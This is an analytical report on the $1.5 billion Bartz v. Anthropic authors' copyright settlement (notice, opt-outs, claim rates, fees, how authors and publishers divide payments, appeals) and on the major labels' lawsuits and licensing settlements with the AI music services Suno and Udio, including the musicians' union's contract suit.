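The administrator collected addresses from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial sources such as Amazon. It sent letters and emails to 594,945 potential class members, who together had an interest in almost every listed book. For 506,194 of these people and companies, at least one message was not returned as undeliverable, and this group had an interest in 99.5 per cent of the books.

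A few objectors complained that the notice steered owners towards claiming and away from opting out. Judge Martínez-Olguín disagreed, because the court had reviewed the wording several times and the notice gave the full range of statutory damages, from $200 to $150,000 a book. The *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC Notice* also explained that, for books with more than one owner, an author who opted out prevented her publisher from being paid for that book.

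Owners had until 9 February 2026 to opt out of the settlement, about a month longer than the court had first allowed. The administrator received 350 valid opt-outs, a small fraction of the number in the Google case, covering 1,802 books. By mid-April, two weeks after the claims deadline, owners had claimed 440,490 books, or 91.3 per cent of the list, a very high rate for a class action. Nobody had claimed or withdrawn the other 40,000 or so. The release covers those books too, so their owners can no longer sue, even if they never knew about the case.

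Ten more opt-outs arrived late, and the judge accepted two. Laura Esquivel, the Mexican novelist, heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline. She speaks Spanish and could not understand the notice, and a stroke kept her from sending her form until 30 March. Her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, sent his form a week late and said he had never received a notice.

The judge refused the other eight requests because the applicants had shown no good excuse. One was Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, who asked on 30 June to leave the settlement. The administrator had posted three notices to his address, and in April he had asked his publisher about the settlement.

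### What class members gave up

Owners of listed books can no longer sue Anthropic for acquiring, copying or training on those books before 25 August 2025, even though only the piracy claims remained in the lawsuit. They can still sue over text that Claude produces, whatever the date, and over anything that Anthropic does with their books from that day on. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) contrasts this limit with the Google Books deal, which failed partly because it covered future conduct.

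These reserved rights may not be worth much. If Anthropic trains a new model on a book that it bought and scanned, the copyright owner can sue, but she would lose under Judge Alsup's reasoning. To win a claim about Claude's output, she would have to show that Claude reproduced a protected part of her book. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic's filters blocked infringing text before it reached users, at least on the evidence he had.

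Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies, except where it has a legal duty to preserve them. Courthouse News Service reported that Anthropic has 30 days from the final judgment to do so. It does not have to delete any models. Some objectors asked for that, and others wanted Claude to credit its sources or a new licensing scheme, but the judge ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement.

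As part of the settlement, Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released models had LibGen or PiLiMi files in their training data. Judge Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of both collections. The statement and the finding are consistent if Anthropic never released those models commercially.

### The owners who sued on their own

About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed joined lawsuits against Anthropic, according to Writer Beware. Esquivel and Castells are among them, and would have lost their claims if the judge had refused their late opt-out forms. The joined suits were still new when the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Authors Alliance also mentions separate suits by Chicken Soup for the Soul and the journalist John Carreyrou.

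Suppose that suing an AI developer costs $5 million, the invented figure from the songwriters' example. If the owners of all 1,802 withdrawn books shared that cost, each book would bear about $2,775. Class members expect roughly $3,100 a book, so at even odds of winning, the owners who left would need an award of about $12,000 a book to do better on average. That is well under a tenth of the maximum award but about sixteen times the $750 that Judge Alsup called the most common award in copyright cases.

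They probably have a better than even chance of winning, since Judge Alsup has already rejected the fair use defence for the pirated library, though another judge could disagree. If that chance is four in five, the award they need falls to about $7,300 a book.

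## Authors against Anthropic: how the $1.5 billion was divided

Owners who stayed in the Anthropic settlement will get about $3,127 for each listed book that was claimed. An author who splits that equally with a publisher will get about $1,564. Lawyers' fees and other costs come out of the fund first and the owners of claimed books share the rest, so each payment depends on those costs and on how many owners filed claims.

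The novelist Courtney Milan did the sum in July 2026 from the figures in Judge Martínez-Olguín's approval order, and Writer Beware published it.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Class counsel's fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Expenses class counsel had already paid | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for later costs | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named plaintiffs, $15,000 each | −$45,000 |
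| Left for owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| Payment for each of 440,490 claimed books | $3,127 |

The payment may still change a little. Most of the reserve is for the settlement's administrator, and the lawyers need the judge's permission to spend any of it. Milan left out the interest Anthropic owes on part of the money. But the count of claimed books is from 16 April, and every additional 10,000 books would lower the payment by about $69.

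Anthropic gets no money back, however few people claim. The roughly 42,000 books that nobody had claimed therefore raised the payment for every other book by about $272. Any money left at the end will also go to class members or, if the sum is too small to share out, to a recipient the court approves, usually a charity.

*Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), by class counsel Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, explains that the $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 books and that Anthropic would have paid $3,000 for each book beyond that. Anthropic saw a draft of the list and could have added about 17,000 books at no extra cost, freeing itself from claims over them, but it did not. The lawyers take this as a sign that the list was complete, and it is fair evidence of that for books that met the registration conditions. But the owners already on the list had no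 financial reason to want a longer one, because each extra book would have slightly reduced their payments.

### Whether the price was low

Many objectors told the judge that $1.5 billion was too little. Statutory damages range from $750 to $150,000 a book, or about $362 million to about $72 billion for all the listed books. The settlement is about four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum.

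It is better to compare the settlement with the likely award at trial multiplied by the chance of collecting it. The fund is $3,109 per listed book before costs. With a 50% chance of collecting, the class would have needed an average award above $6,200 to do better at trial, and with an 80% chance, about $3,900. Juries can award far more than the usual $750 when the copying is wilful, and Anthropic had already lost on fair use.

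Judge Martínez-Olguín thought the objectors had not weighed the risks realistically. The class might not have survived Anthropic's appeal. A verdict in the billions was also risky, because some courts doubt that the Constitution allows statutory damages to accumulate across a very large class.

Her answer explains why the class could not expect anything like $72 billion. It doesn't show as clearly that the class could not have won $3 billion, which a jury would have reached by awarding about $6,200 a book. That depends on how a jury would have treated a company that knowingly used pirate libraries, and on whether an appeals court would have let a large award stand.

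Class certification probably increased the settlement amount. Several mediation sessions after late May 2025 had produced no deal, but the two sides reached one within six weeks of Judge Alsup's certification order.

### Why the judge cut the lawyers' fees

The settlement let class counsel ask for up to 25 per cent of the fund, or $375 million. They first asked for 20 per cent, or $300 million, and later for 12.5 per cent, or $187.5 million. The judge awarded $101.6 million, or about 6.8 per cent.

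American judges usually base a class lawyer's fee on either a percentage of the fund or the hours worked. Federal courts in California normally start from 25 per cent of the fund. Under the other method, judges multiply the lawyers' hours by their hourly rates to get a figure called the lodestar, then adjust it for risk and results. The appeals court for the western states has warned that 25 per cent of a very large fund may give lawyers a windfall, so Judge Martínez-Olguín used the lodestar.

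She accepted 34,382 hours of work, about a third of them still to come, at rates from $550 to $2,250. The value of that time, called the lodestar, was $27.1 million, and the lawyers had requested almost seven times as much. Courts in that appeals court's region generally award one to four times the lodestar. She chose 3.75, noting that the case was new and that the lawyers could have ended up with nothing. Compared with the 12.5 per cent request, her decision added about $195 to the payment for each claimed book.

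The lawyers had a decent argument for a higher fee. By their account, Anthropic disclosed the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads only on the eve of the main court arguments, after they had pressed for its records, and the settlement rests on those downloads. A fee based on hours gives lawyers little extra reward for finding such a claim, and it gives lawyers in later cases less reason to hold out for a larger settlement. The judge replied that any adequate class counsel should do this work and that the multiplier already rewarded it.

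Her 6.8 per cent was a much smaller share than the 20 per cent of nearly $2 billion that another judge of the same court awarded in a settlement over payments to college athletes. But the lawyers in the Anthropic case told her that the multiplier in the athletes' case was only 3.3 or 3.4, which makes her award slightly more generous relative to the hours worked.

The lawyers' time and expenses came to almost $30 million, about six times the invented $5 million in the songwriters' example, although the total includes more than a year of work on distributing the money. An author with one book would not have come out ahead after paying even a thousandth of that.

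Several terms in the Anthropic deal address the abuses that judges look for in class settlements. Anthropic remained free to contest the fee. Class counsel will receive it in instalments as Anthropic pays into the fund, and the court will hold back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for where the money went. If they work fewer hours than they predicted, the judge can withhold some or all of that tenth.

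The three named plaintiffs asked for $50,000 each. The judge thought this unreasonable because they had not shown that they risked retaliation. She gave them $15,000 each for reviewing filings, sitting for depositions, travelling to hearings and helping to negotiate the deal.

### How owners came to claim nine books in ten

Writer Beware reports estimates that average participation in class actions is below 10 per cent. In this settlement, claims covered 91.3 per cent of the listed books. Judge Martínez-Olguín made a similar comparison, citing a suit against New York City in which another judge described an 86 per cent claim rate as "magnitudes above the average for class action cases".

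The size of the payment explains part of the difference, because people are more willing to spend an evening on a form that may bring in $3,000 than on one that brings in $10. Class counsel also contacted the owners of almost every book directly, answered their questions by phone and email, and worked with writers' and publishers' organisations that class members already knew.

Publishers probably explain much of the rest. On 19 March, eleven days before the deadline, owners had claimed only 264,809 books, a little over half the list. Class counsel told the court that some of the largest class members had yet to file. Four weeks later the total had risen by about 176,000. A publisher can claim for its whole catalogue at once. On its *anthropic settlement* page for authors, the University of California Press promises to file for every affected title it knows of and pass its authors' details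 to the administrator.

The 91.3 per cent figure is the share of books claimed, and it probably overstates the share of owners who filed, because a book counts as claimed if either its author or its publisher sends in a form. If each had a 70 per cent chance of filing, independently of the other, 91 per cent of books would be claimed even though 30 per cent of authors had not filed.

Those authors may still receive their share. If a publisher's form names the author, the administrator will try to contact and pay her. An owner who cannot be reached or does not respond forfeits the money, according to the settlement website, which Writer Beware quotes in a reply to a reader. A publisher's claim can therefore help an author who never heard of the case, if the publisher has her current address. Several authors told Writer Beware that their publishers had never contacted them about the case.

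### How authors and publishers split a payment

When the lawyers first brought the settlement to Judge Alsup on 8 September 2025, he postponed his decision until they had clarified the terms and filed a plan for distributing the money. He then sent the parties 34 questions. Class counsel filed the plan two weeks later with 16 supporting statements, then submitted 53 pages of answers. Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September. Because of the delay, copyright owners could see how a payment would be split before they had to decide whether to stay in the class.

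For trade and university press books, the author and publisher each get half unless one of them asks for a different split. Class counsel chose this default because contracts for such books commonly divide the proceeds of copyright suits equally. Contracts for textbooks and other educational titles vary too much for a default, so claimants must state in good faith what share their contracts give them.

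Writer Beware advises that an author should get the whole payment if her contract has ended and her rights have gone back to her (a "reversion"). A self-published author normally gets it all too. The table shows how these rules divide the payment for five books that each earn $3,127. The 15 per cent share for the textbook is invented.

| Book | Author | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Self-published novel | $3,127 | None |
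| Novel in print, equal split | $1,564 | $1,564 |
| Novel whose rights went back to the author before Anthropic copied it | $3,127 | None |
| Textbook whose contract gives the author 15 per cent | $469 | $2,658 |
| Book written for hire, which the publisher owns outright | None | $3,127 |

When claimants for the same book disagree, the administrator first asks them to settle the dispute between themselves. If they can't, it goes to Theodore Cheng, a special master (a neutral decision-maker appointed by the court). Nobody can appeal his decisions, and the contracts and arguments that claimants send him stay secret.

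Authors and publishers had opposing interests in this plan, but the court did not divide them into subclasses. The parties in the Google Books case had done so. The named plaintiffs were all writers, and they helped negotiate the plan. Publishers had two law firms of their own, which had an agreement with class counsel. The 2011 freelance ruling had required separate lawyers where negotiators set different prices for different groups. Here the negotiators could reply that they had set one price for every book and left authors and publishers to divide it under contracts they had already signed.

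That reply is less convincing for claimants who accept the default without checking their contracts. A different default would have moved a great deal of money. If all the claimed books were split equally, publishers would collect about $689 million, eight times what the class saved when the judge cut the lawyers' fee request. But only two objections challenged the plan, and at least one complained that the dispute process left out authors' agents and that Cheng would favour publishers. The judge overruled them after checking Cheng's credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts. Authors Alliance noted that fees were the only part of the plan the approval order discussed at length.

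### Whether publishers deserve half

Publishers have a good legal claim to a share. As the Authors Guild explains, an exclusive licence that pays royalties makes the publisher the legal owner of the rights it licensed, so Anthropic infringed the publisher's rights too. An equal split is also generous to the author if the payment makes up for lost sales, because on a $20 paperback with a 10 per cent royalty she would have earned $2 from each copy sold.

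Many authors still resent the split because they think piracy and AI training hurt them most. One complained to Writer Beware that her publisher had already earned back every advance it had paid her. Publishers showed little interest in the suit until they learned how much it would pay, according to Writer Beware.

The settlement pays for pirated downloads, which weakens the case for dividing the money according to who held AI training rights. But the release also covers past training. It is debatable whether old publishing contracts gave publishers any right to license books for AI training. If a contract did not, the author gave up more than the publisher did for the same money.

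Bloomsbury, a British publisher, announced that 14,087 of its titles were on the list. If it split each title's payment equally with the author, it would receive $1,564 per title, or about $22 million in total. Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware named publishers as the settlement's big winners. Comparing Bloomsbury's total with a single author's cheque is a little misleading, because the total covers thousands of books, whose authors would also collect about $22 million between them.

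Size matters more when the author and publisher disagree. A publisher can check one standard contract and apply the answer to hundreds of titles. An author contesting the default split on one book can win at most $1,564, which would pay for less than three hours of the cheapest lawyer on class counsel's team. Because claimants' papers stay secret, one author's win does little to help another with the same contract. The equal split is fair for a book that is still in print and whose contract shares lawsuit proceeds equally. For other books, it favours whichever side can better afford to check and argue.

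### Mistaken claims and old contracts

The administrator sent claimants notices in early September 2026 to let them compare their claims, and some authors found that their publishers had claimed the whole payment. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) collected examples under a headline about incorrect claims on authors' payouts. The Authors Guild then reported that some publishers had chosen 100 per cent by mistake and were correcting their forms. These may well have been honest errors, but an author who did not check the notice had to rely on her publisher to find the mistake.

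Reversions, in which a publisher's rights return to the author, also complicated the division. If the rights returned before Anthropic downloaded the book, the publisher had no rights for Anthropic to infringe. If they returned afterwards, the publisher can argue that it still held the licence when the copying happened.

Other books have been out of print for years but remain under contract because nobody completed the paperwork to revert the rights. One author told Writer Beware that her publisher reissued four of her slow-selling titles, in her opinion only to keep the rights. In September the Authors Guild (2026) publicly asked publishers to give up their claims on long out-of-print books and to compensate authors whose books they had failed to register, but it had no power to make them do either. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites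 the Guild, reports that in late November many publishers were still contesting authors' shares on out-of-print books.

Wizards of the Coast, which makes the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, owns about 400 of the listed works outright because writers produced them for hire, so those writers had no claim. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026), from the news pages of a company that sells AI writing tools, reports that the publisher is passing the payments on to them, although the settlement did not require it. At about $3,000 a work, the payments come to roughly $1.2 million, but Girdwood (2026), in *D&D writers secure Wizards of the Coast's full share*, put the amount at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

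### The appeals

Three appeals followed the approval order, two of them from lawyers who wanted part of the fee. Judge Alsup had worried about what he called "add-on" law firms and had said that only class counsel could be paid. Judge Martínez-Olguín followed the same approach and refused fees to every firm the court had not appointed. Publishers Coordination Counsel, the firms that had represented publishers, appealed on 19 August 2026, the last day allowed. CDAS, another firm the court had not appointed, also appealed, but only over its own share, and it did not ask for a larger total.

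These two appeals concern the lawyers' money, not the payments to owners. A class member's appeal threatened a longer delay because she objected to the settlement itself, including the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees. She filed it on 31 August, twelve days after the deadline, and the appeals court told her to file again in the proper form.

Under the settlement, payments can begin only after the time for appeals has run out or the courts have resolved any appeal against approval. The first payments went out in November, so the class member's appeal had probably ended or no longer blocked them. The fee appeals may take longer without delaying payments to owners.

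### The first payments and the last $450 million

Anthropic agreed to pay the fund in four parts:

- $300 million soon after preliminary approval in September 2025
- $300 million soon after final approval in July 2026
- $450 million by 25 September 2026, or within 30 days of final approval if a "qualified financing event" had taken place
- $450 million by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a second such event if that came sooner

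Anthropic had already confirmed one qualifying event by March 2026, so the third part fell due shortly after final approval. The first three parts add up to $1.05 billion, or 70 per cent of the fund. The parties said in a court filing on 23 October that they expected to start paying owners in the week of 23 November, according to the summary in PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website gives the same week and puts the first instalment at about 70 per cent of each award.

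Claimants received a notice on 13 November listing the books due for payment and had until 20 November to dispute a split. Anyone who did lost her place in the first round of payments for that book and had to wait until the parties resolved the disagreement. An author short of money therefore had a reason to accept a share she thought was wrong. The writer and claimant Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained that the notice's emphasis on disputes could make people think they had to act to be paid, when those who agreed with the split could ignore it.

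The first instalment was $2,203.56 a book, or about $1,102 each if the author and publisher split it equally. Faisal reports that Courtney Milan had received hers by 26 November. The remaining 30 per cent or so, about $924 a book by Milan's calculation, depends on Anthropic's last payment.

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) and Faisal both treat the offering as the second qualifying event, which would make the final payment due around 19 December. Class counsel's court papers confirm the 30-day deadline. The settlement website says only that owners will get the rest after Anthropic's final payment, so the December date rests on the news reports. If the offering did not count, Anthropic could wait until September 2027 to pay.

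## Record labels and their settlements with Udio and Suno

The three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio on their own behalf rather than as a class action. Universal and Warner have since settled some of their claims in return for licence income and some control over how the AI services work. They have kept the prices secret. An author with a book in the Anthropic settlement, by contrast, can find out how much the book earned, because a judge had to approve that class settlement in public.

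### The 2024 lawsuits

The three companies sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York on 24 June 2024. Suno and Udio each turn short written descriptions into finished songs. The labels alleged that both had copied vast numbers of recordings to train their models. To show this, they typed in descriptions of famous records and listened to the results. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) recounts that one description of 1950s rock and roll produced 29 songs resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode".

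Suno and Udio claimed fair use, and the labels could have lost on that defense. By October 2025 two federal judges in California had ruled for AI companies that trained on books. But Suno and Udio had far more at stake than the labels. The suit against Suno listed 560 recordings, worth at most $84 million in statutory damages, and the labels called that list illustrative. At the legal minimum of $750 each, a million recordings would cost Suno $750 million. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that an early funding round valued Suno at about $500 million.

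Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony must be allowed to see Warner's deal with Suno* describes how labels use this uncertainty. An AI company may eventually win, but it could wait years for a ruling and owe hundreds of billions of dollars if it loses, so paying for licences now is safer.

### What Universal and Warner agreed

| | Universal and Udio | Warner and Udio | Warner and Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
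| Announced | 29 October 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Payment for past copying | Yes, amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Licence | Recordings and compositions, for a new service | Recordings and compositions, for a new service | New models to replace the old ones |
| Where users' songs can go | Only inside Udio | Only inside Udio | Paying users can download a limited number a month |
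| Artists' choice | Opt in to the new service | Opt in for voices and compositions | Opt in for name, image, likeness, voice and compositions |
| Shares in the AI company | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Universal Music Group (2025) called its settlement with Udio "compensatory" but gave no figure. Udio would launch a subscription service in 2026, trained on authorised and licensed music. Until then, its existing service would continue as a "walled garden" that songs made there could not leave. Radio X reported that Universal's artists and songwriters can choose whether to take part in the new service.

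Warner's deal with Udio is similar. Users will be able to make remixes, covers and new songs with the voices and compositions of people who agree to it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG settles Udio lawsuit, strikes licensing deal for 'next-generation' AI music platform*.

Suno settled with Warner Music Group without accepting a walled garden, so paying users can still download songs. It agreed to build licensed models in 2026 and retire the old ones, to end downloads for free users, and to cap paying users' monthly downloads unless they pay extra. Hollywood Entertainment News' *AI-Music Heavyweight Suno Partners With Warner Music Group After Lawsuit Settlement* reported that Suno Studio, the company's product for heavy users, kept unlimited downloads. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner.

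The Suno deal may give artists less control than its opt-in suggests. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, promised an opt-in for the use of an artist's "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs", in a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes 'landmark' deal with Suno*. He did not mention training on recordings. A singer can therefore stop fans from generating songs in her voice, but she may not be able to keep her albums out of the training data, which depends on a contract she probably cannot read.

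Suno released the new models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired the old ones. Its chief product officer said the company trained v6 from scratch and used no data from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, 2026, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*). The music companies BMG and Believe had also signed licences by then. But Suno has not said which catalogues it trained on or how much music they contained (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*).

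### What the secrecy hides

The labels receive part of Suno's revenue, starting from the day v6 launched, and they decide how to share it with artists, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). An artist who wants to check her share would need to know the total her label received and how the label divided it into categories.

The categories matter because Warner's deal with Suno combined the end of a lawsuit, a licence and the sale of a business, Songkick. In a hypothetical example, a label receives $100 million for such a bundle and pays artists a quarter of the money that relates to music. Artists share $22.5 million if the contract prices the business at $10 million, but $15 million if it prices the business at $40 million. Nothing public suggests that Warner overpriced Songkick, but artists have no way to check.

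Shares raise a similar problem. Investors valued Suno at $2.45 billion in November 2025 and $5.4 billion in June 2026. If Warner had taken one per cent of the company in the settlement, its stake would have grown from about $24.5 million to about $54 million in those seven months, ignoring dilution. AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc* lists the equity terms as undisclosed, so Warner may hold no shares.

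Even a generous share may not reach an artist as cash. Labels commonly pay an advance and keep the artist's royalties until they have earned it back. If AI income counts towards the advance, an artist who still owes her label $50,000 and earns $2,000 from AI licences would owe $48,000 and receive nothing. The law firm Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* raised questions about Universal's deals, including whether AI income would count in this way, when artists would be paid, whether they could audit the figures and whether anyone would tell them how often the service used their work. The firm has a link to the artists' side, since one of its partners sits on the board of the Music Artists Coalition, a campaign group.

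### What Udio's users lost

Udio turned off downloads as soon as it settled with Universal. Its subscribers could no longer put their songs on streaming services or use them in personal projects, and many were furious. One called the change "absolutely unbelievable" in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025).

After a few days of complaints, Udio gave users a 48-hour window, starting on 3 November, to save their existing songs, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Udio's chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, also offered free credits, but The Decoder's *Udio's copyright deal with Universal Music frustrates users* reported that he did not promise to change the policy. Users could spend the credits only on making more songs that had to stay inside Udio.

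Universal insisted on this because it believed Udio had built its models on stolen recordings, and because the models' songs could compete with the originals on streaming services. But Udio's users had not copied anything, and the service they had paid for changed overnight because of a contract between Udio and Universal. Users had two days to download their songs, and anyone who missed that window could play them only inside the app. Copyright owners in the Anthropic case, by comparison, had more than four months after preliminary approval to decide whether to leave the settlement.

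Starstruck, the replacement service, may give users less control than the old one did. The musicians' union cites a press report that users will have to pick a participating artist and recording before they generate anything. The rights holders will own the result.

### A settlement without a fairness hearing

No judge considered whether any of these three deals was fair to artists or users. Judge Dennis Saylor, who is hearing the Suno case, approved Warner's withdrawal from it in January 2026, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, but he had no settlement amount to review because the case was not a class action.

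A class action over recordings would have given many artists a say. In the Anthropic case, authors who had sold their rights in return for royalties were members of the class, so recording artists who earn royalties might well have been members too. As members, they would have received notice and could have objected or opted out. Judge Alsup also refused to approve the Anthropic settlement until he had seen a plan for dividing the money, whereas Universal and Warner did not have to show anyone a plan for theirs.

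Udio's subscribers had nobody to write to about the settlement except Udio. In a class action, they would not have been class members, but outsiders can write to the judge considering a class settlement, as the National Federation of the Blind did in the Google Books case.

Universal and Warner will also earn money from future use of their music, an arrangement that a class of copyright owners would find hard to get. The Anthropic settlement covered only past conduct. Judge Chin's main objection to licensing Google's future business does not apply to the labels' deals, because the two labels licensed music they own or control.

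### What a strong owner can win

The labels argue that they protect artists better than artists could protect themselves. Universal told reporters that it strikes "responsible AI licensing agreements" to make sure artists are paid. Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music* quotes Warner as saying it was setting limits on AI "on the behalf of artists everywhere".

Warner negotiated a deal under which Suno retired every model it had trained before then. The class in the Anthropic case did not get a model withdrawn, and a single songwriter would have had no chance of doing so. Universal used its position in the same way with Udio. In September 2026, Universal also licensed its music to another AI company, ElevenLabs, for a service on which fans can remix tracks by artists who agree to take part (Universal Music Group, 2026).

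Some of these gains also help musicians who have no major label. Streaming services generally divide a pool of subscription money according to plays. If AI songs took five per cent of the plays, every human musician's income from the pool would fall by about five per cent. A rule that keeps Udio's songs inside Udio protects all human musicians, including those who did not pay for lawyers. This fits Olson's theory, in which one member of a large group may gain enough from a shared benefit to pay for it alone.

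A label can, however, keep the money from a settlement. The Artist Rights Alliance, a group led by musicians, welcomed Universal's first deal but asked whether independent artists, session musicians and songwriters would be protected. It said that licensing must be open to all creators, "not just to major corporate copyright holders". Session musicians, who play on other people's records, soon had their own lawsuit.

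### The musicians' union against the labels

The American Federation of Musicians represents tens of thousands of professional musicians in the United States and Canada. It sued Universal and Warner in a New York federal court on 5 June 2026 over the licences to Udio and Suno. On 24 July it filed an amended complaint that replaced Warner's parent company with two of its labels, Warner Records and Atlantic. Sony has no settlement with either AI company, so it is not a defendant.

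The union is suing over a labour contract, not copyright. A drummer paid for one session usually has no copyright to sue over, and her share of any award might not pay for a day of a lawyer's time. The union can bring one case for everyone the contract covers.

That contract is the Sound Recording Labor Agreement. Article 21(a) applies when a company takes a record made under any such agreement since January 1954 and uses it "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The company must pay the musicians who played on the record what they would have earned for making it for the new purpose, under whichever union agreement covers that purpose. Other paragraphs of Article 21 set a percentage of licence income for certain uses, such as video games.

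Suppose a violinist earned $500 for a record in 1995 and the label now licenses the track for a film. If the union's film agreement would pay $700 for the same session today, the label owes her $700. These amounts are invented.

The company must also notify the union of each new use, identifying the recording, its date, the artists on it, the intended use and the licensee.

The union argues that training an AI model and generating songs with it are new uses because the agreement does not cover them. It believes that thousands of the licensed recordings fall under the agreement. According to the complaint, Universal and Warner have paid the musicians nothing for these uses and have not identified any of the recordings. The union wants the court to declare that the labels broke the contract and to award an unspecified sum in damages, interest and legal fees.

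### The missing rate

In August, Universal asked the court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argued that Article 21(a) sets no price itself and only applies one from another union agreement. Because no union agreement covers AI, they said, Universal owes nothing, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit*.

Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music asks court to dismiss US musicians' lawsuit* reports that Warner made the same argument and added others. Warner said that music services like Suno and Udio did not exist when the parties signed the agreement in March 2023. It also argued that no contract entitled the musicians to AI money, so they had lost nothing and the union had no standing to sue. Finally, it accused the union of asking a judge for terms that the union was trying to win in negotiations over the next agreement.

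At a hearing on 21 July the union's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that the agreement has no rate for AI use. But Judge Edgardo Ramos told the labels that they were presumably profiting from the licences, "so why shouldn't you pay the authors of that music?" He compared the dispute to the one over sampling in rap, which unions, artists and labels eventually settled by negotiation. Universal's lawyer agreed with the judge's summary that the company had to sit down with the union or the artists and work out how much they would benefit.

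Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* describes the written answer the union filed on 4 September. The union argues that the agreement's rate for sampling, which includes copying part of a recording into a computer for use in another song, could apply to some of what the AI companies do. It had also argued that AI songs may end up in films or on streaming services, where rates already exist. It pointed out to the court that in 2024 the labels themselves had warned of AI songs that "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists".

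The demand for payment looks like the weaker half of the case. Under the clause, the amount owed depends on another agreement, and the union has admitted that no agreement covers AI. Sampling is an imperfect comparison because listeners can hear a sampled recording in the new song, but they usually cannot hear a training recording in a song the AI generates.

The demand for notice looks stronger, because a label can send a list of recordings without a price being set. Warner argues that it has no duty to notify the union of a use that no union agreement covers. The union replies that a company could then escape the clause by never sending a notice. Even if the union won only on this point, it would learn whose work the labels had licensed, which would help it negotiate.

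The main contest may be in the negotiations between the union and the labels, who have already exchanged proposals on AI pay. Warner's lawyer told Judge Ramos that the two sides had settled similar disputes by bargaining, which produced the rates for video games and foreign licensing. But a rate agreed for future licences might not cover the money the labels received in 2025.

Judge Ramos has paused the exchange of evidence and encouraged both sides to keep talking. The last written arguments on whether to dismiss the case were due on 11 September, and four days later Houghton (2026) still described the dispute as ongoing in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*.

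### Why Sony and Universal are still suing

Universal and Sony want AI songs to stay inside the service that made them, according to Complete Music Update. Suno has refused, and its talks with them have stalled. AI Law Wiki also mentions disagreements over fees and shares. Warner accepted Suno's limits on downloads, perhaps because it is the smallest of the three companies and wanted a quick payment, or because Suno offered something undisclosed.

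The two labels' concern about exports has some support. The streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that it was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 44 per cent of its new uploads. By July the share was above half. These figures count uploads rather than plays, though, and many of the tracks may have hardly any listeners.

Sony is still suing Udio even though Udio has accepted a walled garden, so the dispute over exports does not explain the lawsuit. Sony may want a higher price, or it may think a court victory would be worth more than any deal on offer. The offers are secret, so outsiders can only guess at its reasons.

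The remaining litigation has grown. Universal and Sony gained access to Suno's training data and concluded that Suno had used millions of their recordings. They asked to add 61,026 works to the 560 listed in their suit. Suno objected that this would delay a ruling on fair use and that the extra works belonged in a separate suit. Judge Saylor agreed with Suno on 18 August 2026. The labels filed that separate suit a month later, over 60,202 recordings, and it also went to Judge Saylor, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

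At the maximum of $150,000 a recording, damages for 60,202 recordings would be about $9 billion, well above Suno's latest valuation of $5.4 billion. At the minimum of $750, they would be about $45 million. The labels also argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). If they are right, retiring Suno's old models achieved less than Warner's settlement promised.

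In August Judge Saylor let the labels add a claim that Suno had obtained recordings by bypassing YouTube's protection against downloading, a practice known as stream-ripping. Suno has admitted that it took audio from YouTube with a downloading program but disputes the labels' right to sue over it. The claim carries damages of up to $2,500 for each violation. The labels could collect on it even if the judge decides that training is fair use, as authors did on their piracy claims in the Anthropic case.

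Sony's case against Udio has followed a similar course. A judge refused to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Sony then filed a second suit, as Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reported. Both sides in each of the original cases expect to ask for a ruling on fair use without a trial.

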